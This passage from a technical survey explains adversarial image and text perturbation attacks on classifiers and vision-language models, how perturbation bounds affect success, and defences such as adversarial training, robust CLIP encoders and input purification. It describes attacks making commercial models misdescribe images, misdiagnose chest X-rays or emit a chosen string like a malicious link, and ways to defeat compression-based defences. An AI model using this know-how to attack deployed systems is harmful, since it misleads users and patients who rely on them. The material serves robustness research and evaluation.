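Otherwise it leaves g_I unchanged. Suppose g_T is (1, 0) and g_I is (−3, 4). With a = 0.7, the weighted sum is (−1.8, 2.8), which moves away from the text target. TGGR changes g_I to (0, 4), so the sum becomes (0.3, 2.8), which moves slightly towards the text target. Near a compromise between the two goals, TGGR removes almost all of g_I and continues towards the text. It therefore works partly by giving the text more weight late in the attack, so a schedule that lowers a over time would be a useful baseline. Huang and colleagues report a success rate of 96% on GPT-4o, up to 14% better than earlier methods.

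The combined gradient never opposes g_T, but a step along its signs can. Suppose g_T is (3, −2, −2) and the refined image gradient is (4, 3, 3), which is at right angles to it. With a = 0.7, the sum is (3.7, 1.5, 1.5), which has a positive dot product with g_T. But its signs are (+, +, +), so a sign step moves equally in each coordinate and changes the text objective by 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 per unit of step size. Momentum can also make the step oppose g_T, because the running sum still contains directions from earlier images. An attack that combines these methods should check the direction of the step it actually takes.

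Attacks that perturb both image and text can face a mismatch between the gradients of the two inputs. Xian and colleagues analyse this mismatch in recommender systems and address it through training. MMAS, an attack by Fang and colleagues that perturbs images and prompt embeddings, includes an alignment term.

The sign of a cosine-similarity term in the loss determines whether it aligns two vectors. Minimising their cosine similarity drives them apart, while minimising one minus that similarity brings them together. Alignment does not always help the attacker. In an untargeted attack on ALBEF, the changes that the image and text perturbations make to the joint embedding should point the same way. On CLIP, moving the image and text embeddings in the same direction can leave their similarity unchanged.

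## How the size of the bound affects success

A larger epsilon ball contains every smaller one around the same input. The best attainable loss therefore can't fall when the bound grows:

$$\epsilon_1 \le \epsilon_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_1} J(x+\delta,y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_2} J(x+\delta,y)$$

A larger epsilon ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so if the smaller ball contains a perturbation that changes the model's answer, the larger one does too. But an attack can miss perturbations that would work, so its success rate can fall as the bound grows. Suppose a model gets an image wrong only when a certain pixel value rises by 3 to 6 levels. If FGSM raises that pixel by the full bound in its single step, it succeeds with a bound of 4 and overshoots with a bound of 8. An attack can prevent this by also trying the perturbations it found under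 smaller bounds, since the larger bound still allows them. If an iterative white-box attack succeeds less often as the bound grows, it probably needs more steps or a different step size.

A larger bound does not guarantee better transfer. The larger ball may contain perturbations that work better against the victim model, but the perturbation is optimised to raise the surrogate's loss, and it may be less effective against the victim than one found within a smaller ball.

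An attack's success under a very large bound reveals little about a model. With a bound of 128 levels, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. A classifier gives that square a single label, which is wrong for every image outside that class.

### The sweep from 1 to 40 levels

Dong and colleagues varied the bound from 1 to 40 levels, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the victim. On the surrogate, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM soon reached 100% success as the bound grew, while FGSM became less successful at large bounds. On ResNet-152, success rose roughly linearly with the bound for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM.

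Momentum lets an attacker reach the same transfer rate with a smaller change to the image. At a bound of 16 levels, the transfer rate was 35.6% for MI-FGSM and 16.2% for I-FGSM. If I-FGSM's rate rose in proportion to the bound, it would need a bound of about 35 levels to reach 35.6%.

The number of steps also grew during the sweep, because Dong and colleagues fixed the step size at 1. Under their rule α = ε/T, a bound of 1 gives one step and a bound of 40 gives 40. At a bound of 1, all three attacks are identical, since each takes a single step along the sign of the first gradient. I-FGSM tends to transfer worse with more steps, so some of momentum's growing lead may come from the extra steps rather than the larger bound.

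No sweep over ε can avoid this problem entirely. A pixel value can move a total of αT, and keeping that distance in proportion to ε requires longer steps or more of them. Fixing the number of steps at least keeps the amount of computation the same for every ε.

The best settings may also change with the bound. In the 2017 competition, the organisers chose bounds between 4 and 16 levels. The winning targeted entry, by Dong and colleagues, took 40 steps on two surrogates for bounds below 8 and 20 steps on five surrogates for larger bounds. Perhaps a small bound rarely allows a perturbation that produces the chosen answer on five models at once.

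### Settings in recent attacks

Recent attacks on image-text models differ in their bounds and in how thoroughly they search within them. HQA-VLAttack, by Liu and colleagues, uses one of the tightest bounds. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider bound and many more steps. Its attack, GDA, concentrates the perturbation on the parts of an image that match a caption. The table also includes HRA, the universal attack from *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, and two attacks from the previous section. Distances are in levels.

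| Attack | Bound ε | Step α | Steps T | Total travel αT | αT/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQA-VLAttack | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| *Transform to Transfer* | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 |
| GDA | 8 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 12.5 |
| HRA | 12 | 0.15 | 100 rounds | at least 15 | at least 1.25 |
| VLP-attack | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 16 | 1 |

A ratio of 1 is enough to reach the bound from the original image, but HQA-VLAttack starts from random noise and needs at least 2. Ratios above these minimums give an attack more chances to correct earlier steps but don't let any pixel end up further from its original value.

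For HRA, the true ratio is much higher than 1.25, because the algorithm updates the perturbation after every batch of 16 image-text pairs. With 1,000 training pairs, for example, it would make 63 updates per round and travel about 945 levels in total.

Success rates from different rows aren't comparable, because a higher rate could come from the bound, the search or the method. The test set can also affect the rate, even when the bound and search are identical. In text retrieval, HQA-VLAttack, computed on ALBEF and tested on CLIP with a vision transformer, succeeds on 52.15% of Flickr30k images and 75.35% of MSCOCO images. The MSCOCO test set has about 25,000 captions and the Flickr30k test set has 5,000, so more wrong captions can outrank the right one on MSCOCO.

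The question that accompanies an image can matter even more. Wang and colleagues optimised images to make InternVL-2.5 give a chosen reply, then changed the question. With PGD, success fell from 92.8% on the original question to 34.1% on similar questions and 3.5% on unrelated ones. With their own method, Attention Hijacking, success fell only from 97.8% on the original question to 95.7% on unrelated ones.

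Some published success rates also include mistakes that the model makes without any attack. For visual question answering on LLaVA, Zhang and colleagues report 64.2% for GDA and 51.2% for clean images. They define success as turning a correct answer into a wrong one, so clean images should score zero. The figures look like error rates instead. If so, the attack raised the error rate by 13 points, which means at least 27% of the correct answers became wrong. A result at ε = 0 shows whether a reported success rate includes mistakes made without an attack.

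### Varying the image and text budgets

The experiments with HRA varied both the image bound and the number of replaced words, using CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder as the surrogate. Success generally rose with either budget. The paper plots these results as curves, but its ablation gives exact rates for the image change alone, one replaced word alone, and both together. Liu and colleagues give the same three rates for PGD, BERT-Attack and a simple combination of the two, with ALBEF as the surrogate. These are R@1 success rates for text retrieval on Flickr30k:

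| Attack and image bound | Victim | Image only | One word only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA, 12/255 | CLIP (ResNet-50) | 67.4% | 40.5% | 76.6% |
| HRA, 12/255 | CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 36.8% | 32.0% | 61.8% |
| HRA, 12/255 | ALBEF | 20.3% | 22.7% | 41.0% |
| HRA, 12/255 | TCL | 24.3% | 35.3% | 52.4% |
| PGD and BERT-Attack, 2/255 | TCL | 3.1% | 12.6% | 17.6% |
| PGD and BERT-Attack, 2/255 | CLIP (ViT) | 9.0% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
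| PGD and BERT-Attack, 2/255 | CLIP (CNN) | 10.3% | 32.7% | 32.8% |

HRA's two changes combine roughly as if they succeeded independently. Independence would give a success rate of 38% on ALBEF, where the actual rate is 41%, and 81% on CLIP with ResNet-50, where the actual rate is 77%.

At 2/255, most of the attack's success on the two CLIP models comes from the word change. On the CNN version, adding the image perturbation raises success by only 0.1 points. On MSCOCO, adding it lowers success from 44.9% to 44.0% on the transformer version and from 47.7% to 47.0% on the CNN version. The combined attack computes the two changes separately, so they can cancel each other out.

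SGA's results in different papers give a rough estimate of how much a larger image bound raises success. With ALBEF as the surrogate, increasing the bound from 2/255 to 8/255 roughly doubled SGA's success on TCL, which has the same architecture, but added only 3 to 6 points on CLIP with the vision transformer. HQA-VLAttack at 2/255 did better on the same CLIP model than SGA at 8/255, so a better attack can raise success more than quadrupling the bound when the victim is very different from the surrogate.

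### Larger bounds on current vision-language models

Zhang and colleagues tested GDA on models that generate text, with bounds of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They asked each model to describe an image, and another model judged whether the description still fitted the clean image. On LLaVA, GDA's success rate rose from 55.4% at 8/255 to 66% at 16/255. Four earlier attacks scored between 28% and 46% at 8/255, and most attacks other than GDA levelled off at around 40% to 50% by 16/255.

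The bound made less difference on commercial models, where doubling it helped far less than using more surrogates and varying the input. At 8/255, GDA succeeded on 16.6% of images with GPT-4o and 12.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. At 16/255, the rates reached at most about 20%. Zhang and colleagues then used three CLIP surrogates instead of one and randomly transformed the input during the attack, apparently keeping the bound at 8/255. Success rose to 80.0% on GPT-4o and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the same attack reached 81.7% on the newer GPT-5.4.

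The lowest success rates may not reflect the attack at all. PNA with PatchOut, one of the weaker attacks, scored 17.6% on LLaVA, yet the average CLIP similarity between LLaVA's descriptions and the clean images was almost the same with the attack (0.3153) as without it (0.3151). The judge probably rejects some ordinary descriptions too, but the paper doesn't report how many, so it is hard to tell whether 16.6% on GPT-4o is much of a success.

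#### When 8/255 is an average

GDA's bound of 8/255 is an average over the image, not a limit on every pixel. The attack computes a mask M with values from 0 to 1, which is higher where the image matches the caption. If M̄ is the mask's average, the limit at pixel i works out as

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\left(r + (1-r)\,\frac{M_i}{\bar M}\right)$$

where r is the share of the budget that the attack spreads evenly. The stated default is r = 0.2. If the mask is 1 on a quarter of the image and 0 elsewhere, pixels in that quarter can change by 27.2 levels and the rest by 1.6. The average is still 8, but the L-infinity norm can reach 27.2. When every pixel uses its full limit, the root-mean-square change is 13.7 levels, compared with 8 under an even bound, so the perturbation is also 71% longer in the L2 norm.

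The paper compares GDA with attacks that can change each pixel by at most 8 levels. Its ablation includes a fairer comparison, in which GDA has the same limit at every pixel. VT-Attack is the strongest of the earlier attacks on these three models.

| Victim | VT-Attack, limit of 8 | GDA, limit of 8 | GDA, average limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 46.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 31.2% | 39.0% |
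| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 35.4% | 41.2% |

With an even bound, GDA's lead shrinks from 7–10 points to 4 or less, and on Qwen2.5-VL it disappears. The uneven bound may help because it concentrates changes on the right pixels, or because it allows larger changes. A researcher could test which by capping the uneven bound at 8 levels, or by applying the same uneven limits to randomly chosen regions.

Dong and colleagues' L2 attack can also make large changes in a few places. Against adversarially trained versions of Inception v3, momentum attacks computed on several surrogate models succeeded 37.6% and 40.3% of the time under the L-infinity bound of 16 levels. Under the L2 bound, which allows a root-mean-square change of 16 levels, they succeeded 59.8% and 66.5% of the time. The L2 version may also have produced perturbations with a larger L2 norm, so these results don't isolate the benefit of uneven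 changes either.

### What epsilon says about visibility

Perturbations with the same L-infinity norm can differ greatly in L2 length, and even those that match in both norms can look very different. The structural similarity index, SSIM, tries to measure this by comparing the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{2\bar a\,\bar b+C_1}{\bar a^2+\bar b^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ab}+C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}$$

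The barred letters are the average pixel values in the two windows, σ² is the variance and σ_ab is the covariance. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixels from 0 to 255. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

Suppose a perturbation changes every value by exactly 8 levels. The table compares three cases, each for a window with an average value of 128:

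| Window | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth (variance 10) | All values rise by 8 | 0.998 |
| Smooth (variance 10) | Random mix of +8 and −8 | 0.55 |
| Textured (variance 2,000) | Random mix of +8 and −8 | 0.98 |

A slight overall brightening preserves the pattern in the window. Random noise with a variance of 64 hides the faint pattern in a clear sky but makes little difference in grass. Both norms are the same in all three cases.

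Zhang and colleagues measured SSIM and LPIPS. LPIPS compares the internal features a neural network computes for two images. It is 0 for identical images and rises as they differ more.

| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| PNA | 0.860 | 0.062 |
| VT-Attack | 0.898 | 0.041 |
| Attack-Bard | 0.892 | 0.040 |
| GDA | 0.916 | 0.037 |

The first three attacks share a nominal bound of 8/255, but their scores differ. GDA scores best on both measures, although it can change some pixels by much more than 8 levels. SSIM averages over the image, so small changes to a large background can offset a strong change to a small object, even though a viewer might still notice the change to the object. GDA also does worse than most of the other attacks on HaarPSI, another measure of image similarity, so the ranking depends on the measure.

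These measures do not replace testing whether people can see the perturbations. Zhang and colleagues use them to assess visibility but report no experiment with human viewers. In their medical test, GDA made GPT-4.1 misdiagnose 61 of 100 chest X-rays. They call the changes imperceptible but do not report that any radiologist looked at them. The crowdworkers in the VLATTACK study judged the model's answers, not the visibility of the changes.

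A simple test would show viewers a clean image and its perturbed version side by side and ask which one the attacker had altered. Viewers who can't see the change will be right about half the time. Repeating the test at several bounds, with images of both smooth and textured scenes, would show at what bound people start to notice the change.

### Reporting two budgets

A limit of one changed word and a limit of 8/255 on pixel changes are in different units, so adding them requires choosing how many pixel levels count as one word. If one attack changes a word and moves pixels by up to 2 levels, and another changes no words but moves pixels by up to 8, the first has the smaller combined bound only if a word counts as fewer than 6 levels.

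Success rates can't be used to work out how large an image change is equivalent to a word change, because the relative effect of the two varies with the model attacked and the task. In text retrieval on ALBEF, HRA's word change succeeded 22.7% of the time and its image change of up to 12 levels succeeded 20.3% of the time. In the same task on CLIP with ResNet-50, the rates were 40.5% for the word change and 67.4% for the image change. When ALBEF had to find the image for a given caption, they were 58.0% and 21.2%.

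The argument that a larger ball contains the smaller one also applies to only some pairs of budgets. A budget of 8 levels and one word includes everything possible with 2 levels and one word. But a budget of 2 levels and one word allows changes that 8 levels and no words forbids, and vice versa, so a higher success rate under one of them doesn't show that its attack is more efficient.

A table with one axis for the image limit and one for the text limit avoids having to convert between the two. For example, a researcher could test all 15 combinations of image bounds of 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels with zero, one and two replaced words. The row with no replaced words shows the effect of the image change alone, and the column with a zero image bound shows the effect of the text change alone. The cell where both are zero shows how often the model or the judge fails without an attack. Each cell should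 include a perceptual score for the images and a check that the original answer is still correct for the changed text.

Curves can show the same results in more detail. For a given number of replaced words, the researcher records the smallest image bound at which the attack succeeds on each example, then plots the share of examples whose smallest bound is at most ε. This curve can't fall as ε grows. If a white-box attack keeps its successes from smaller bounds, a binary search over 16 whole-level bounds finds each example's smallest successful bound, if there is one, in at most five runs. A transfer attack may succeed at 4 levels and fail at 8, so the researcher has to test every bound and should report the success rate at each one separately.

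## Using the same steps to train and test robust models

Adversarial training runs the attack loop while the model is still learning. The trainer perturbs each input within the epsilon ball and teaches the model to give the right answer anyway. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem with two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} J_{\theta}(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

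Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner loop keeps θ fixed and runs PGD on a batch of inputs to raise the loss. The outer loop keeps the perturbations fixed and changes θ to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. The next batch needs new perturbations because the model has changed.

### What the inner loop costs

Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, and so does the parameter update. Training with ten inner steps therefore takes about eleven times as much compute as ordinary training, and training with two steps takes about three times as much. The inner steps also have to be long enough to reach the bound, or training only makes the model robust to weaker perturbations.

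Awad and colleagues used free adversarial training, a version that needs less computation. A single backward pass can give the gradients for both the input and the parameters, so this method updates both at once and repeats each batch several times. They used four repeats, steps of 0.6 levels and a bound of 2 levels. Their robust ResNet-50 classified 60.6% of clean images correctly. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 31.5% at the training bound of 2 levels but 8.2% at 5 levels, so robustness fades quickly outside the training bound.

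Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. For the eight larger architectures that Awad and colleagues used as attack targets, average accuracy was 78.3% with ordinary training and 64.3% with adversarial training.

### Robust image encoders

Mao and colleagues applied adversarial training to CLIP's image encoder. Their method, TeCoA, uses cosine similarity to compare each perturbed image with one text per ImageNet class, such as "a photo of a dog", and trains the encoder to give the correct text the highest similarity. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) identified two weaknesses. The training uses no texts outside the ImageNet classes, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on an embedding's length. Doubling an embedding's length therefore leaves the TeCoA loss unchanged, but it changes the input to LLaVA's language model.

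Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or texts. It trains the new encoder φ to give a perturbed image the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left\|\phi(x_i+\delta_i)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\right\|_2^2$$

The two encoders are identical at first, so the inner loop needs a random start, as do other attacks that compare an image with its own clean embedding.

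Schlarmann and colleagues trained both kinds of encoder on ImageNet for two epochs, with ten PGD steps of 1/255. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table gives average accuracy on 13 other datasets.

| Image encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
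| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

For FARE, doubling the training bound lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points and raised accuracy under the larger attack by 12 points. With the larger training bound, clean accuracy fell much more on satellite images (from 62.6% to 18.3%) than on pictures of pets (from 93.2% to 87.1%).

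PCAM, a dataset with two classes of tissue image, also distorts the averages. FARE trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on its clean images and 50.2% under both attacks. A model that always gave the same answer would do about as well, and no perturbation could lower its accuracy. Without PCAM, the FARE and TeCoA encoders trained at 4/255 are practically tied under the larger attack, averaging 31.0% and 30.9%.

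FARE's advantage is clearer when the encoder is part of a larger model. Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoders into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest. On VQAv2, the original model scored 74.5% on clean images and 0% under attack at 4/255. With FARE trained at 4/255, it scored 68.3% on clean images and 30.5% under attack. TeCoA did slightly better under attack, at 31.7%, but scored only 63.2% on clean images.

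Another experiment tested whether an attack could make LLaVA output an exact string, such as a link to a malicious site. At 4/255, the attack worked in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with the FARE encoder trained at that bound. No successes in 150 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

Later work has kept similar training settings. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains with two steps at 1/255 or ten steps at 2/255, then tests with 100-step PGD and other attacks. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a 23.84% gain over FARE in robust accuracy and a 3.41% loss in clean accuracy, so there is still a trade-off between the two.

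### Hardening the text encoder

A robust image encoder doesn't protect the model from altered text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann et al., 2025) adapts FARE's objective to CLIP's text encoder in a method called LEAF. The text bound is an edit distance of one, so the attack may insert, delete or replace one character.

LEAF's inner loop searches without gradients. It picks 50 random positions in a sentence, tries a space at each one, and keeps the position that gives the highest loss. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. The number of trials doesn't depend on the length of the sentence, so the search can process a whole batch together. It took 3.2 seconds per batch of 128 sentences, compared with 15 and 118 seconds for two versions of Charmer, a more thorough character attack. After one epoch of training,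 accuracy under attack was about 60% for all three.

Training on one random edit per sentence raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, while searching among 50 candidates raised it by 18.7. The search therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the 18.7-point gain.

LEAF forbids edits that create a new English word. Otherwise the encoder would learn to give similar embeddings to words with different meanings, such as "cat" and "car". Without this rule, retraining the text encoder lowered clean ImageNet accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5%.

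The next table shows the effect of making each encoder of CLIP (ViT-L/14) robust. The image task is ImageNet classification, attacked at 2/255. The text task is sorting news items by topic, with one character changed.

| Robust encoders | Images, clean | Images, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
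| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

The robust encoders also help in retrieval. When two characters of the query were changed, the ordinary model ranked the right picture first 30.7% of the time, down from 49.1%. With both encoders made robust, the rate fell only from 48.7% to 40.2%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and tested each kind of attack separately, so their results don't show how well the model would resist coordinated attacks such as Co-Attack and SGA. They left out word replacements because these often change a sentence's meaning.

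### Training against coordinated perturbations

*Band Together* does train on image and text perturbations together, though in a recommender system. Xian and colleagues consider a seller who alters a product's image and text embeddings so that the system recommends it to more people. Their inner loop moves each embedding one gradient step, to the edge of an L2 ball whose radius is 10% of the embedding's length. The step is meant to increase both the recommender's loss and the alignment between the image and text gradients, which otherwise tend to favour different groups of users. The outer loop lowers a weighted sum of the losses on clean and perturbed embeddings.

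They tested the result with a ten-step PGD attack that promoted 100 unpopular products one at a time. The hit rate is the average share of users who see the product among their top 50 recommendations. Recall measures how well the system recommends products that users actually chose. These results are for VBPR, one of two recommenders they tested:

| Products and training | Hit rate before attack | Hit rate after attack | Recall (top 10) |
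|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, ordinary | 0.667% | 4.143% | 0.0503 |
| Baby, separate perturbations | 0.622% | 2.451% | 0.0484 |
| Baby, coordinated perturbations | 0.621% | 1.544% | 0.0476 |
| Clothing, ordinary | 0.036% | 1.438% | 0.0384 |
| Clothing, separate perturbations | 0.031% | 0.312% | 0.0343 |
| Clothing, coordinated perturbations | 0.030% | 0.038% | 0.0333 |

Coordinated training nearly eliminated the attack's effect on clothing but reduced the system's recall by 13%. The attack still more than doubled the hit rate on baby products.

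Coordination barely strengthens the attack itself, so it isn't clear why it helps so much in training. Against the ordinary model on baby products, adding the alignment term raised the hit rate after the attack only from 4.111% to 4.143%. Xian and colleagues tuned the alignment term's weight, so some of the benefit may come from that extra tuning. With MMGCN, the other recommender, coordination made little difference on baby products.

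Their sweep of training bounds also shows that training at a larger bound can improve robustness to attacks at smaller ones. On clothing, a one-step attack with a bound of 2.5% raised the hit rate by 34% for the model trained at 5%, and by 3% for the one trained at 10%. In FARE, the encoder trained at 4/255 also did better against attacks at 2/255 than the one trained at 2/255.

### Why transfer attacks can overstate robustness

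The developer of a defence has the model's own gradients, and these may reveal perturbations that a transfer attack misses.

Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed images by up to 4/255 to attack LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, then gave the same images to LLaVA with FARE. The captions scored 105.3 on CIDEr, about as high as for clean images. When the attack used the FARE model's own gradients, the score fell to 40.9.

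An attack that uses the right model's gradients can still be weak if its update rule is unsuitable. Awad and colleagues attacked each of their 36 robust models with PGD and with MIG, which accumulates normalised integrated gradients (averages of gradients along a path from a black image to the input). At a bound of 5/255, PGD reduced the robust DenseNet-121's accuracy to 8.1%, while MIG reduced it to 16.6%. PGD was the stronger attack on all 36 models at this bound, although MIG takes about seven times as long. The MIG tests used 1,600 images and the PGD tests 50,000, but sampling error is far too small to explain such gaps. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of momentum from that of the integrated gradients.

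Testing with too few attack steps can also make a model look safer than it is. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the undefended LLaVA at 2/255 to make it output exact strings, they succeeded 59.3% of the time with 500 iterations and 100% with 10,000.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD reduces the risk of a badly tuned step size by adjusting it during the attack. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Each iteration makes an ordinary PGD step to a point z, then combines that step with the image's previous movement:

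$$\begin{aligned}
z &= \Pi\!\left(x_t+\alpha_t\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\right)\\
x_{t+1} &= \Pi\!\left(x_t+0.75\,(z-x_t)+0.25\,(x_t-x_{t-1})\right)
\end{aligned}$$

As in the heavy-ball method, this momentum can't build up while a pixel value is stuck at the bound. If a value has stayed at +8 levels and α is 2, the first gradient that points inward moves it to +6.5.

The step size starts large and can only shrink. At set checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves it if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving, it restarts from the best image found so far. An attack that jumps back and forth over a maximum triggers the halving, so its steps get shorter until it can settle. The user still has to choose the bound, the loss and the number of iterations.

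### Checks for hidden gradients

A model can have gradients that are useless to an attacker and still be easy to fool. Suppose a classifier multiplies all its class scores by 100. Its answers stay the same, but a lead of 0.5 for the correct class becomes 50. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class then rounds to exactly 1 and the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. PGD has no direction to follow, and normalising a zero gradient doesn't provide one, although a small perturbation might still change the answer.

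Changing the loss exposes this problem. The DLR loss, which Croce and Hein designed for Auto-PGD, divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the lead and the gap by 100, so the loss and its gradient don't vanish.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with DLR, followed by FAB and Square Attack. Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients, so it can succeed where gradients are hidden. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, so combining attacks can lower the measured accuracy even when they are equally strong. If two attacks each fool half the images, accuracy under both together can be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how many images fool the model under both attacks.

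Schlarmann and colleagues used the same principle for captioning. They attack each image with several reference captions in turn, and use the slower, more precise computation only on images that the earlier attacks fail to break. With FARE in OpenFlamingo, another image-text model, a single earlier attack at 2/255 left a caption score of 67.9. The combined attack lowered it to 30.4 and took 40 minutes instead of five hours.

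Some checks of a robustness result need no new attack. Accuracy should level off as the number of steps grows; if it is still falling at the largest number tried, the result is only an upper limit on robustness. Accuracy should also approach zero, or the score of a constant guess, when the bound becomes very large. If a transfer attack or a one-step attack beats a many-step white-box attack at the same bound, the white-box attack has probably failed. Passing all these checks makes hidden gradients less likely but doesn't rule them out, so the attack should also account for how the particular defence works.

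By these standards, the evidence for *Band Together* is still limited. Its strongest attack takes ten steps and uses one kind of promotion loss. Running this attack for longer, changing the loss, and transferring perturbations from the undefended recommender would take little extra work.

### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training can also help attackers, because robust models often make better surrogates. In Awad and colleagues' transfer tests at 16/255, adversarially trained target models lost about 16 points of accuracy when the perturbations came from ordinary surrogates and 51 points when they came from robust ones.

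Awad and colleagues attribute this to features that different models share. Maps of the pixels that influenced each model offer some support, though a few maps cannot establish the explanation. For a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feathers and background texture.

Robust surrogates don't always produce stronger attacks. Attacks made with an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, while those made with a robust DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0%. The ordinary surrogate was also more effective between two EfficientNets and between two vision transformers. An attacker who knows the victim's architecture and expects ordinary training may therefore prefer a closely related ordinary model.

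The transfer tests also used a bound eight times as large as the one in training. White-box PGD had already reduced most of these robust models to around 10% accuracy or less at 5/255, so their failure at 16/255 is unsurprising. Robust surrogates have yet to be tested for the same advantage within the training bound, but a transfer test of a defence should still include them. The FARE captioning test used only surrogates with the original CLIP encoder, which may be one reason the perturbations transferred so poorly.

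### Purifying and compressing the input

Some defences leave the model unchanged and try to remove the perturbation from the input. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) runs a counterattack at test time, using CLIP's own image encoder to compute a second perturbation that moves the image's embedding away from where the attack put it. This avoids retraining but adds gradient computations every time someone uses the model.

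A defender can use less computation by compressing the image instead, for example by reducing each colour value from 256 levels to 16, so that values become multiples of 17. Most changes of 2 levels then disappear. But 94 rounds to 102 and 92 rounds to 85, so an attacker who lowers a pixel value from 94 to 92 changes the model's input by 17. About a quarter of possible pixel values are close enough to a rounding threshold for this to work, so an attacker who knows about the compression can use it to enlarge the perturbation.

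Rounding also hides gradients, because a very small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. To get around this, the attacker can apply the real compression in the forward pass and treat it as if it changed nothing in the backward pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, whose 2018 work Awad and colleagues cite, defeated defences based on JPEG compression this way. If a defence makes random changes to the input, the attacker can average gradients over many of them. If the defence is a counterattack like the one for CLIP, the attacker can include the defender's steps in the loop and optimise the resulting image.
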